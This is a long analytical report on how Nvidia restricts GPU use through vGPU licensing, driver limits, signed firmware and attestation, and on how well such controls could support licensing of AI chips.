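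If the license server fails at 9:00 on a Monday morning, a VM that runs vGPU for Compute and boots at that moment cannot get a license. It computes at full speed until 9:20, then slows to an idle level until the server comes back. A second such VM that already holds a license can keep working at full speed until about the same time the following Monday. But VMs request a license whenever they boot, so if someone restarts the second VM on Wednesday while the server is still down, it should also slow down after 20 minutes.

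With version 16, the first VM would drop to 15 frames per second at 9:20 and to 3 frames per second at 9:00 on Tuesday, when programs that use CUDA would also stop working. The second VM's one-day license would expire by Tuesday morning. In its guide to version 16, Nvidia mentions only a warning at that point. Presumably the usual restrictions then apply, since Nvidia refers customers who ask about lost connections to the same rules.

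A frame-rate cap is an effective restriction on a virtual desktop, because at three frames a second the pointer jumps and text appears in bursts, but it would not hinder a program training an AI model. The restrictions that matter for training are the loss of CUDA and, in the compute product, the drop to an idle level. Full capability returns as soon as the VM obtains a license, although the user may have to restart some programs.

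Nvidia is open about these restrictions. An unlicensed Windows VM shows a pop-up, an unlicensed Linux VM writes a message to its log, and Nvidia's help text for the licensing screen lists the cap of 3 frames per second and the loss of CUDA. On VMs set up for deep learning with software from the virtualization company VMware, the driver's status can read "Unlicensed (Restricted)", which VMware attributes to a faulty or expired token. The exception is Nvidia's pricing guide, which says that vGPU software "runs with or without a valid license server connection" so that connection problems don't spoil the user's experience. That is true of a short outage, but during a longer one the software keeps running only with the restrictions in place.

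### Where only the contract applies

Nvidia's driver checks for a license in only some of the uses that require one. The guide to version 20 lists the deployments where Nvidia enforces the requirement through software and those where it relies only on the end-user license agreement. In the table below, "whole GPU" means a GPU that is either assigned entirely to one VM (pass-through) or in a server that runs no VMs (bare metal).

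| Deployment | License needed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared GPU for virtual PCs | vPC or vWS | Software |
| Shared GPU for virtual workstations | vWS | Software |
| Shared GPU for streamed applications | vApps | Software for one user, contract for the rest |
| Whole GPU for professional 3D graphics | vWS | Software |
| Whole GPU for ordinary PC applications | vApps | Contract only |
| Microsoft RemoteFX, an alternative way of sharing a GPU | vPC | Contract only |

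Enforcement is roughly in line with the money at stake. If 30 people share a server for streamed applications, the software checks for only one license. Nvidia relies on the contract for the other 29, which together cost $290 a year. The software does check for all 29 when they are vWS licenses, which together cost $7,250.

With a whole GPU, the administrator chooses the license and the driver withholds features that a professional would miss, so the driver also doesn't need to detect what the owner is doing. On Windows, a GPU with a vApps license drives one display at 1280×1024, while a vWS license allows up to four displays with far higher resolutions. An engineer could still open a 3D program on the small display, but few would want to. Nvidia has in effect used screen resolution, which is much easier to control, as a stand-in for purpose. A rule about AI would need a similar stand-in,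 but it would be harder to find a restriction that a determined user could not tolerate.

Where only the contract requires a license, Nvidia's own diagnostic tool reports the product as licensed even when the virtual machine has borrowed no license. An inspector therefore could not tell from that report whether the customer had paid.

### How strong the checks are

The signed token, encrypted traffic and clock check are sensible precautions against mistakes and casual cheating. But the part of the driver that decides whether to slow the GPU runs in the customer's VM, and the customer may also own the license server. In April 2021, enthusiasts made consumer cards pass for models that support vGPU (Subramaniam, 2021, *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards*). Others have since imitated the license server.

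Later hardware has reduced the first of these weaknesses. According to Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization*, GPUs from the Ampere generation onward divide themselves through SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to the server as several virtual ones. Older GPUs lack this feature, so software has to divide them. When Nvidia stopped its driver from blocking GeForce cards in virtual machines in 2021, it said that these cards do not support SR-IOV (AleksandarK, *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs*). A newer gaming card may therefore lack the function itself, not just permission to use it.

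It is unclear how completely Nvidia removed the function. One user in the forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?* recalled that the 2021 method worked only up to the RTX 20 series and that Nvidia had physically disabled the function in later chips. But Tom's Hardware's list of supported chips included the GA102, which Nvidia used in the RTX 30 series. Either way, the hardware change doesn't stop an imitation license server from working with a data-center card, because Nvidia sells those cards with the function intact.

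### Why customers still pay

Nvidia can tolerate these weaknesses because most of its vGPU customers have little to gain from exploiting them. A company with 100 designers would save $25,000 a year at list price by evading vWS licenses, or $250 per designer, but it would have to rely on a setup that Nvidia will not help repair for their daily work. Nvidia accepts support calls only from customers with a current support subscription, and it distributes the vGPU software only through its licensing portal. The subscription also covers security patches and new versions, which a large company can hardly do without on machines that hold its designs.

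Such a company's own auditors may also check that it has paid for its software, and Nvidia's driver license obliges the company to answer reasonable questions about compliance. Nvidia expects customers to count their own users. It recommends the license server as a way for administrators to track how many licenses they need, so for an honest customer the server is largely a bookkeeping tool.

Tom's Hardware doubted that a hosting service built on unlocked gaming cards would be good enough to sell, and noted that the 2021 method was useless to most users because it did not work with Windows or VMware. The large cloud companies use official licenses. Alibaba Cloud and Microsoft Azure supply the license with the service, while Amazon, Google, Baidu and Tencent either supply one or accept one that the customer has bought.

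Hardly any of these reasons to pay apply to a buyer who has smuggled its GPUs, so the scheme's commercial success is poor evidence that its checks would stop such a buyer.

### What Nvidia already operates

The scheme is better evidence of Nvidia's willingness to restrict its chips and its ability to administer permits. For 11 years, Nvidia has run a system that degrades its data-center chips when a permit lapses. The system now covers cards as recent as the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia was still updating the licensing documentation in November 2026. The company has worked out how to issue permits to isolated sites, how long to let customers keep working during an outage, and how to recover permits from machines that crash. Proposed offline licensing schemes, under which a chip would work only while it held a signed, expiring permit, would face all these problems.

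Nvidia enforces the licensing in software and with the buyer's knowledge, unlike the hidden kill switches it has publicly opposed. The license applies to the virtual machine (VM), not the chip. The server checks whether the customer has an unused license, but not who is using the VM or what they are computing.

The permit also does not cover every use of the GPU. Nvidia's AI Enterprise documentation describes software enforcement for VMs that use vGPU for Compute, but Nvidia also offers ordinary drivers for computing on its public download site. An AI developer training a large model would normally give each job whole GPUs, often without VMs, and could do so without contacting the license server.

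## Driver limits that Nvidia later relaxed

Nvidia still has its data-center clause and vGPU licensing, but it has loosened or dropped several smaller limits in its driver. The limits may have stopped bringing in sales, or Nvidia may have been responding to rival products, complaints or widespread evasion. Nvidia has said little about its reasons, so they have to be inferred from what it gave up, what it kept, and when.

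### GeForce cards in virtual machines

In 2014 Nvidia's driver began blocking GeForce cards from running in passthrough, where one virtual machine has the whole GPU. Windows showed only "Code 43", a general error for a device that has stopped working. In *[PATCH] kvm*, Williamson (2014), then an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, traced the block to driver 337.88.

The driver checked for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A hypervisor creates and runs VMs, and it normally identifies itself to them with a short signature. The driver stopped if it found KVM's signature. Williamson found that the driver loaded and worked once the signature was hidden or changed, so the cards could evidently work in a VM. The check was weak because it relied on information from the hypervisor, which the computer's owner controls.

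Williamson proposed an option to hide the signature. Another developer replied that this was futile because Nvidia would put cleverer checks in its next version. Williamson answered that Nvidia would then anger more users and drive them to AMD. In July 2014, Derumier (2014) proposed in *[PATCH] disable kvm cpu signature if x-vga is enabled* that Proxmox, a widely used virtualization product, automatically hide the signature for VMs with a passed-through graphics card.

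Nvidia added another check, this time for signs of Microsoft's Hyper-V, and users learned to disguise those too (Williamson, 2016, *Small patch for those that have nVidia cards*). Nvidia seems to have added no further checks after that. *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine* (Kővágó, March 2021) describes a working GeForce setup that still used the same two disguises. Nvidia had apparently left in place, for at least five years, a check that hobbyists could defeat.

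The check still constrained some businesses. In September 2017 a Red Hat customer with a Quadro P400, an entry-level Nvidia workstation card, asked Red Hat to support the disguise in its commercial product and supplied the code. *[RFE] support in qemu-kvm for the "hidden state" feature in libvirt* (DeVolder, 2017) records the request and its refusal by Williamson, who had written the original disguise. He explained that Red Hat was an Nvidia partner and could not in good faith add a feature to enable cards that Nvidia did not support for this use, nor could it help customers who relied on the feature. He advised the customer to upgrade to a supported card.

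Nvidia does not seem to have given a public reason for the block. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu* had heard that the company classed it as a known bug it would not fix, and assumed that Nvidia wanted to keep cheap cards out of data centers. Williamson (2015), in *Cannot fix Error 43 for GTX 680*, suspected that Nvidia wanted people to buy Quadro cards. Neither had inside knowledge, but the block could certainly steer buyers toward Quadro cards. In *Hiding hypervisor from guest to prevent Nvidia Code 43*, a forum thread, a user whose firm ran kitchen-design software on its servers wanted four new cards. Suitable Quadro P4000s cost over $1,000 each, and the user thought GeForce RTX 2070s would do the job for nearly half as much. The user mentioned no obstacle except Code 43, which at those prices was worth about $2,000 to Nvidia.

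Nvidia lifted its block on GPU passthrough in driver 465.89, released on March 30, 2021. According to StorageReview, the change covered every GeForce card from the Kepler generation (2012) onward. For laptops, support began one generation later, with Maxwell, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia finally switches on GeForce GPU Passthrough*. Nvidia described the feature as a beta and suggested it for Linux users who wanted to play Windows games and for developers testing games on both systems.

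Each GeForce card could serve only one VM. In the notice reproduced by TechPowerUp, Nvidia told customers who wanted to share a card among several VMs to use its Tesla, Quadro or RTX enterprise products. Nvidia therefore gave up some Quadro sales to people who needed one VM per card, but kept its vGPU business. By then the driver license also forbade using GeForce cards in data centers, so large operators still had a reason not to use them.

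The date is hard to explain by a change in the market. GeForce cards were scarce in early 2021, so Nvidia hardly needed a new feature to sell the ones it could make. One member of the mailing list where Kővágó reported his test responded that he wished he could buy a card.

### The cap on video encoding

Since the Kepler generation, Nvidia's GPUs have included a dedicated video-compression circuit called NVENC. It works separately from the processors that draw images or run CUDA programs, and people use it to stream games, edit video or convert files on a home media server. The driver limits how many videos a computer can encode at once on most GeForce cards, but lets higher-end professional cards encode as many as the hardware can handle.

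The cap seems to have replaced a stricter control. In *Session count limitation for NVENC (No Maxwell GPUs with 2+ NEVENC sessions?)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user recalled that developers once needed a special license key to use NVENC, and that a GeForce GTX 750 Ti could run more than two encodes with such a key. According to this user, Nvidia then dropped the key so that everyone could use the encoder, but limited the number of encodes.

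To apply the limit, the driver sorts cards into "qualified" and "non-qualified" models and counts the encodes running on all the non-qualified cards in the computer. In *Quadro vs GeForce for Parallel Encoding*, a 2017 thread, a developer with two Titan Xp cards expected to run four encodes, two on each. The third failed with an out-of-memory error, whatever the size of the video. Until version 5 of Nvidia's video software, an even cruder rule applied, under which a single low-end card in the machine limited all the cards, including the expensive ones, to two encodes in total.

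Nvidia gives no technical reason for the cap, and its documentation lists it under "licensing policy". The cap usually protected sales of Quadro cards. When the developer in the older thread asked for a cheaper alternative to a Tesla K40c, someone replied recommending the Quadro K2200 and M6000. Techgage, a hardware review site, called uncapped encoding one of the lesser-known perks of Quadro cards, and noted that people had needed a professional card to run media servers with many streams.

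Nvidia has raised the cap four times. It told developers about the 2020 increase, from two to three, in its *NVENC Application Note* (2020), but people mostly learned of the increases from changes to the support table on its website. TechPowerUp noticed the 2020 increase that way. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* dated the next increase by comparing the table with an archived copy from March 18, 2023. The January 2024 date for the rise to eight is second-hand, from *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024), a discussion among users of the media server Emby, but it is consistent with the May 2023 and March 2024 editions of Nvidia's note, which give caps of five and eight. Kayo33 (2025) reported the latest increase in *Number of NVENC sessions*.

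| Encodes allowed at once | In force from |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2015 or earlier |
| 3 | Mid-2020 |
| 5 | Late March 2023 |
| 8 | January 2024 |
| 12 | December 2025 |

Nvidia did not mention the cap in the release notes for its December 2025 driver. The video software company vMix confirmed the new limit by starting 12 encodes on an RTX 5070, as described in *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes*. A regulator relying on such a limit might also have had to run a test to learn that the manufacturer had loosened it.

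The encoders also got faster, but the cap rose more quickly. In 2020, by Nvidia's figures, one Turing-generation encoder could compress between 180 and 766 frames of full high-definition video per second in the common H.264 format, depending on the settings. It could therefore handle 6 to 25 streams at 30 frames per second, so a cap of three left at least half of its capacity unusable for ordinary streaming. Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note* now gives 227 to 977 frames per second for the Blackwell generation, or 7 to 32 streams. At the best-quality settings, an encoder can handle only about 7 streams, fewer than the current cap of 12. The cap still restricts people who run many fast, lower-quality streams or whose computers have several encoders. Those people are more likely to be running a business.

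People had been removing the cap for years. In July 2018, two years before Nvidia first raised it, a user replying to a request for help in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC* (Yugandhar, 2018) pointed to a public method for doing so. According to *News Posts matching #NVENC*, TechPowerUp later added the modification to its tool for customizing Nvidia drivers and eventually dropped the "experimental" label. One of the Emby users concluded that Nvidia had realized it could not beat the hackers with a limit that existed only in software.

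### The Titan Xp and professional graphics

On July 31, 2017, Nvidia released driver 385.12, a beta that made the Titan Xp much faster in some professional graphics programs. The company claimed "3X more performance" in the 3D animation program Maya. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks Certain Professional Features for TITAN Xp Through Driver Update* (2017), the update unlocked features that Nvidia had reserved for Quadro cards. In the release notes quoted in *New 385.12 BETA Driver From Nvidia* (2017), Nvidia described the changes as "performance optimizations" and did not say that it had been limiting the card.

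The tests in Techgage's *Quick Gage* partly support the idea that Nvidia had been restricting the Titan Xp through its driver. Techgage compared the card on the old and new drivers, alongside a Quadro P6000, a far more expensive card with the same chip design. In a benchmark of typical work in Maya, the new driver brought the Titan Xp level with the Quadro. In another benchmark, which measured only how fast Maya redraws the scene on screen, the Titan Xp got slower. Techgage could not explain the difference but suspected the age of the tests. Removing a restriction should not slow anything down, so the update probably included other changes to the code. Still, a driver update alone raised the Titan Xp to the Quadro's level in the first benchmark, which suggests that Nvidia had chosen not to do this earlier.

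Nvidia's driver can apply an optimization to one model of card and withhold it from another. Nvidia extended the gains from driver 385.12 beyond its newest card. eTeknix's *NVIDIA 385.12 Driver Unlocks Titan Xp Prosumer Performance* reports that a Reddit user measured improvements on an older Titan X.

About a month earlier, AMD had launched the Radeon Vega Frontier Edition for the same buyers, and it had just introduced two professional cards, the Radeon Pro WX 9100 and the Radeon Pro SSG. Fudzilla's *Nvidia releases new driver for Titan Xp* described the driver as Nvidia's counterattack. The Titan Xp cost about $200 more than the standard Frontier Edition, and instead of cutting the price, Nvidia gave buyers a reason to pay the difference. Nvidia had relaxed this limit where AMD was competing for workstation buyers, but later that year it added the data-center clause to the same card's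 license, tightening a limit where AI developers depended on CUDA.

### PhysX alongside a rival's card

PhysX is Nvidia's software for simulating physical effects in games, such as smoke and falling debris. An Nvidia GPU can speed up these calculations, and some players used a cheap GeForce card for PhysX and a faster Radeon card from ATI, then AMD's graphics brand, to draw the images. Windows Vista had prevented this because it could not run two makers' display drivers together, but Windows 7 allowed it again. Nvidia then blocked this setup in its own driver, starting with version 186.18 in 2009.

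The driver turned off PhysX acceleration whenever it found an active GPU from another company, even a basic one built into the motherboard, according to TechPowerUp (2009). TechPowerUp also reported that the block affected the dedicated physics cards that Ageia, the original developer of PhysX, had sold before Nvidia bought the company. HotHardware wrote in *Here We Go Again* that it had seen no concrete proof of this, and thought that if the block did affect those cards, it was probably a bug.

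This time Nvidia gave reasons. A representative cited development expense, quality assurance and "some business reasons" in a statement printed in HotHardware's *New NVIDIA Drivers Disable PhysX If A Non-NVIDIA GPU Is Detected*. The quality argument has some force, because Nvidia would have had to test its software beside a competitor's driver that it did not control, but it could have left the combination working without supporting it. The block encouraged anyone who wanted PhysX to buy an Nvidia card for the main graphics as well, whereas the earlier limits steered buyers from GeForce to Quadro.

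bit-tech's *Mix ATI & Nvidia?* (2009) pointed out that the block affected few people. Even so, modders produced a way around it within days of the first wide press coverage. On May 28, 2010, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Restriction on ATI GPUs with NVIDIA GPUs Processing PhysX* (2010) reported that beta driver 257.15 no longer had the block. That spring, months after ATI, Nvidia had begun selling its own cards for DirectX 11, then the newest standard for game graphics. This may have made it less worried about people pairing a Radeon with a GeForce.

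But the beta driver might have lacked the restriction by mistake, and it is not established that Nvidia removed it deliberately or kept it out of later releases. The 2010 report is too limited to count as evidence that Nvidia changed its policy.

### Why Nvidia relaxed its limits

The explanations overlap, because a rival's card or a popular hack may be what stops a limit from helping sales. Almost any limit that a company drops voluntarily can be described afterward as no longer worth keeping, so the claim that Nvidia drops limits once they stop helping sales is useful only if it predicts which limits Nvidia will relax, and how far.

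The evidence that competition led Nvidia to relax a limit is strongest for the Titan Xp. Nvidia updated the driver within weeks of AMD's launch, in the market AMD was targeting. This is still evidence from timing alone. Nvidia never named AMD as the reason, and it might have prepared the update before it knew how good AMD's cards were. The case is weaker for the encoding cap. Intel and AMD also make video encoders, and the developer who asked about cheaper cards had already built his streaming system on Intel's, but none of Nvidia's four increases to the cap followed a rival's product as closely as the Titan Xp driver did.

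The dates suggest that widespread evasion was not why Nvidia relaxed Code 43 and the encoding cap. Users could get around Code 43 within days of its discovery, yet Nvidia kept it for almost seven years. A way to remove the encoding cap was already public while the cap was still two, and Nvidia then raised it only to three. Nvidia still has a cap, which would have little point if evasion had made it worthless. Evasion probably did make the changes less costly for Nvidia, because many of the hobbyists who benefited had long been getting the same thing for free.

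User pressure is the weakest explanation on its own. People complained about all of these limits, often for years before Nvidia relaxed them. They complained at least as loudly about the data-center clause, which Nvidia kept and later tightened. Pressure may have helped where little money was at stake. The 2023 increase in the encoding cap covered cards going back to the Maxwell generation, first sold in 2014, so it benefited existing owners and gave them no reason to buy a new card. The change therefore looks more like goodwill than an attempt to sell hardware.

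The limits Nvidia kept are better evidence for the sales explanation than the dates when it relaxed others. It allowed one VM per GeForce card, but not the sharing that competes with vGPU. Home users could run more encodes, but Nvidia still didn't allow the unlimited number that a commercial service might want. It also kept the data-center clause and vGPU licensing, where more money was at stake, even though people evaded both. The mining limiter, which Nvidia removed soon after Ethereum stopped using mining, fits the sales explanation more clearly than any of the four driver limits.

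AMD's alternatives were weakest where Nvidia's limits protected the most money, so these cases cannot show whether Nvidia would keep a lucrative limit if it faced a strong competitor.

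## Signed firmware and security processors inside Nvidia GPUs

Code 43 and the encoding cap were both in the driver, where hobbyists could get at them more easily than a limit inside the GPU. Since 2014, small processors in Nvidia's GPUs have reserved some functions for firmware signed by Nvidia. Signing protects any limit that Nvidia writes into the firmware, though it does not itself limit use. Several proposals for licensing AI chips would build on signing.

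### How a GPU checks its firmware

Nvidia uses a private key to sign a short fingerprint, or hash, of each firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. If someone changes even one byte of the file, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

The chip must also check signatures against the right public key. If the key were stored in an ordinary file, a buyer could replace it with another. Manufacturers therefore store the key, or a hash of it, permanently in the chip, either in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that can be burned only once. The first code that checks signatures must be permanent too. Engineers call this fixed starting point the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

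Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how this works in Nvidia's GPUs up to the Ampere generation of 2020. Falcons are small control processors, several to a GPU, that handle tasks such as startup and power management. Their firmware can run at three levels of privilege. Code at the highest level, "heavy secure", can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware itself checks its signature. On an Ampere GPU, the process runs roughly as follows:

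1. After a reset, a boot ROM (code permanently wired into the chip) checks FWSEC, a security program stored in the vBIOS. If the signature is valid, FWSEC runs at the highest level.
2. FWSEC checks the firmware for other small processors, including the one that manages power, and loads it. The computer has not yet loaded Nvidia's driver.
3. When the driver loads, it has FWSEC set aside a protected region of memory for power-management data. After that, only heavy-secure code can access the region.
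4. The driver passes a signed loader called Booter to the GPU's security engine, SEC2. Another boot ROM checks it.
5. Booter checks the GPU's main firmware and starts it on a larger processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP).

The driver delivers some of the firmware files, but code inside the chip controls whether they run. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that hardware in the newer generations also prevents anyone from changing the firmware after it loads, until the next reset.

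The effect of a failed check depends on the firmware. Without a valid loader, the main firmware never starts, and a driver that needs it cannot use the GPU. On the first GPUs to require signed firmware, a failed check could still leave some functions working. Nvidia engineer Courbot (2016) explained to Linux developers that some processors on these GPUs needed authenticated firmware to access certain registers, the small memory locations through which software controls hardware.

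### Keeping old firmware out

A valid signature doesn't expire. Suppose Nvidia signs version 5 of some firmware, discovers a security flaw, and signs a corrected version 6. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so someone who wants to exploit the flaw can reinstall that version.

Manufacturers deal with this by giving the chip a version counter, usually made of fuses. In the example, the chip would burn a fuse after the update to record that it requires version 6 or later. It would then reject version 5 even though the signature is genuine, and nobody could turn the counter back.

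The FWSEC image carries one or more 3,072-bit signatures and a field for signature versions, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the Linux kernel documentation. Nvidia says it added the ability to revoke firmware over the Turing and Ampere generations. For customers who use Nvidia's security features on HGX Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later, a note in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This might mean that the chip rejects the older version or merely that Nvidia won't help with it.

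A counter can also stop people from evading a use limit by installing an official firmware version that lacks it. But the counter rises only on chips that receive the update. Someone with smuggled GPUs can keep the old firmware indefinitely, unless they need a newer driver or have to prove to someone else that the firmware is current.

Counters can also hurt honest owners, who may be unable to undo an update that makes the card slower or noisier. A counter can make a new restriction as permanent as a security fix.

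### The signature requirement and Nouveau

On September 26, 2014, Andy Ritger of Nvidia told the developers of Nouveau, the open-source driver, that parts of the company's new Maxwell chips would work only with signed firmware. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (Ritger, 2014), he described the set of restricted functions as "pretty small" but expected it to grow over later generations. He suspected the signing requirement would "not be the most popular decision".

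The table combines dates from *nouveau*, a 2022 talk by Airlie, a maintainer of Linux's graphics code, with Nvidia's descriptions of its security features.

| Generation | Introduced | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Second-generation Maxwell | 2014 | Signature requirement for some functions |
| Volta | 2017 | Authentication of firmware with AES, a standard cipher |
| Turing | 2018 | GPU System Processor |
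| Turing to Ampere | 2018–2020 | Encrypted firmware, revocation, defenses against electrical tampering |
| Hopper | 2022 | On-chip root of trust for attestation |
| Blackwell | 2024 | Encryption of traffic between GPUs |

In a post about its H100 data-center chip, Nvidia traces its firmware protection back to Volta. According to Ritger's message and the Linux code, Nvidia first required signatures three years before Volta.

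Ritger offered to let Nouveau distribute Nvidia's firmware, but *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, a preview for developers, did not appear until February 2016, about 17 months after his message. Until then, owners of GeForce GTX 900 cards had no open-source 3D acceleration. Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* reported that the release made this acceleration possible, but that Nouveau still could not "reclock" the cards (change their clock speeds).

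Reclocking means changing the speed at which the GPU runs. A GPU normally starts at a low speed, and the driver has to raise it for demanding work. On the new cards, this required signed firmware for the power-management processor, and Nvidia did not give that firmware to Nouveau. An owner who installed Nouveau on a fast gaming card therefore got only part of the full speed that the same card reached with Nvidia's closed driver.

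Besides limiting clock speeds, signed firmware hindered Nouveau's development. According to Airlie, developers found it hard to justify work on a driver that would be slow whatever they did, and Nouveau had only one full-time developer by 2022. Supporting the secure startup process took a lot of time. The firmware Nvidia supplied for Nouveau had also diverged from the firmware in its own driver, and only Nvidia could really debug it.

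Nouveau's slowness also made it a weaker way around the 2017 data-center clause. Signed firmware therefore made that contract term harder to avoid, although the firmware had nothing to do with data centers. Even at full clock speed, Nouveau would have been a poor choice for an AI company, because it still lacked support for general computing in late 2023.

There is no good evidence that Nvidia adopted signing to weaken Nouveau. Ritger asked the developers how best to release firmware to them, and most Nouveau users had already paid for their cards. Neglect explains the delay about as well as hostility does, and the result for owners was much the same either way.

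### The GPU System Processor and the open kernel modules

Turing GPUs, introduced in 2018, added the GSP. Its core uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may build processors for. Nvidia gradually moved work from the driver on the host computer into firmware on the GSP. By 2022, according to Airlie, that firmware contained most of the proprietary functions.

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system. This was a large change, because Linux developers had long criticized the company for secrecy. Linux distributors could now package the modules more easily, and developers could inspect the code, change it and build their own versions.

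The release opened only part of Nvidia's driver software. According to Nvidia's announcement, the open modules used the same firmware as the closed driver, and CUDA and the other programs above the kernel stayed closed. Nvidia's driver documentation says the open modules depend on the GSP, so they can't support GPUs older than Turing. According to Airlie, Nvidia could publish the remaining kernel code because it had moved its "secrets" to the GSP. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) similarly observed that Nvidia uses a large closed program inside the GPU to do much of what AMD and Intel do in their Linux kernel drivers.

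Nvidia opened the code that owners could already modify with enough effort, and kept the signed code closed. A check like Code 43 would be very weak in an open module, since anyone could delete it and rebuild the driver. If the check were in GSP firmware, the owner couldn't remove it unless the chip's defenses had a flaw. The open modules may have made Nvidia less dependent on hiding its driver code.

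Nouveau also benefited, because Nvidia allowed it to use the GSP firmware, which manages clocks. Corbet (2023) reported in *A Nouveau graphics driver update* that Linux could now run newer Nvidia GPUs at full speed without Nvidia's driver. The first version came nine years after Ritger's message and worked by default only on the Ada generation, the RTX 40 series, though users could switch it on for Turing and Ampere. Cards from the second Maxwell generation, Pascal and Volta did not benefit because they have no GSP.

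The developers still depended on Nvidia for the firmware. Each GPU needed two files of 20 to 30 megabytes, many of the firmware's functions had no documentation, and its interface could change with any release. An outsider can now write a driver that raises the clocks, but the driver must do so through Nvidia's firmware.

### Proof of identity in Hopper and Blackwell

With the H100, Nvidia extended these checks so that an outsider could verify the state of a GPU. The feature is part of confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, even from the people who run the computer. A hospital might use it to analyze patient records on rented GPUs without letting the cloud company read them.

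The hospital first needs to confirm, through a process called attestation, that it is dealing with a real H100 running approved firmware. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses, keeps the matching public key, and issues a certificate for it. As the GPU starts in confidential mode, it records hashes of its firmware and selected settings, since recording the chip's entire state would be impractical. It then signs a report of these hashes.

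The hospital's software, or a service that Nvidia runs, checks that the certificate traces back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked it, and that the measurements match the reference values Nvidia publishes for its driver and vBIOS versions. The hospital's virtual machine allows CUDA programs to use the GPU only after these checks succeed.

A site without internet access can check the report locally, but Nvidia warns that the site's information about revoked certificates may be outdated. Withdrawing vGPU licenses from isolated sites poses a similar problem.

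Nvidia supplies nearly everything in this process, but it doesn't decide whether a GPU may work. The server's operator can turn confidential computing off, and the H100 then runs normally. If Nvidia revoked the GPU's certificate, the hospital should refuse to use it, but the same GPU could keep training models for an owner who never asked for an attestation report. To turn attestation into a use limit, somebody would have to make the chip's operation depend on the result.

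The identity hardware is already widespread. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential-computing support for the H100 and H200, and also for the H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market in response to American export controls.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, found that Nvidia's official material covered many of the system's technical details sparsely or only in passing. The researchers had to work out much of the design by examining and instrumenting the software. This lack of documentation may matter more to a foreign government asked to rely on the reports than to a customer who already trusts Nvidia.

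### What signed firmware can enforce

The simplest use of signed firmware is to limit clock speeds, voltage and power, and many of these settings are stored in the vBIOS. Before Nvidia added signature checks, enthusiasts routinely edited the vBIOS to make their cards faster or quieter. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), the checks had effectively ended this practice over the preceding decade. The checks can also help a manufacturer sell similar boards at different prices, because the owner of a cheaper board can't simply rewrite its power limit to match a better one.

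Signed firmware can also control particular functions. Nvidia uses it to protect the memory that holds decrypted films, so the GPU's owner can watch a film but cannot easily copy it. Nvidia's engineers later wondered whether the same approach could protect customers' computations, and this led to confidential computing. In 2021 the company also used what it called a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the vBIOS to protect its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

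All these uses give Nvidia reasons to maintain the system regardless of any one limit. Nvidia could drop Code 43 when it no longer seemed worthwhile, but dropping firmware signing would upset film studios and cloud companies. Signed firmware would give a government a more durable base for a chip control than most of the limits Nvidia has built for its own sales.

A valid signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the GPU is being used for. The same signed firmware will run a climate simulation, a game or the training of a dangerous AI model. To limit one of these uses, Nvidia would also have to write firmware that recognizes it.

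Attestation does not solve this, because the GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration but not the purpose of the customer's program. In full confidential mode, the GPU also switches off its performance counters, which programmers use to measure what the chip is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could use the counters to infer what the GPU is working on. An inspector could do the same, so the mode that gives the best proof of a chip's identity also hides useful evidence about its workload.

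### How the protections have failed

The most serious known failure in Nvidia's GPUs affected the Falcon processors' secure startup. According to NIST's *CVE-2021-23201* (2021), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a user with elevated privileges could find and load flawed firmware, then use it to "generate valid microcode". The chip could then accept low-level code that Nvidia had never approved. MITRE's *CVE-2021-23201* lists the affected GPUs as Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing, along with several Tegra chips, which combine a GPU with a general-purpose processor.

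The use of AES may help explain how this was possible, though neither database entry gives the technical cause. With AES, the same secret key both creates and checks an authentication code, so a chip that can check firmware also holds the key needed to approve new firmware. The later signatures in the Linux documentation use RSA, and a chip needs only the public key to check those.

The attacker needed elevated privileges, meaning administrator-level control of the computer. That requirement usually makes a flaw less alarming, because an outsider would first have to break in. It doesn't help when the goal is to restrict the computer's owner, who already has that control.

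It is less clear whether Nvidia could repair chips it had already sold. New firmware can remove the flaw, but an attacker can load the old version again unless the chip rejects it. Nvidia says it introduced its revocation feature with Turing and Ampere, which suggests that the older affected generations had no good way to reject old firmware.

A flaw in the boot ROM is worse, because no update can change the ROM. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalog of threats to embedded devices, uses as an example Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip Nintendo used in its Switch game console. Researchers found a flaw in the chip's fixed startup code. An attacker needed the console in hand, but Nvidia could correct the flaw only by making new chips. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a researcher, Amber Katze, also broke the secure startup of a later Tegra chip, using physical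 access to its USB port.

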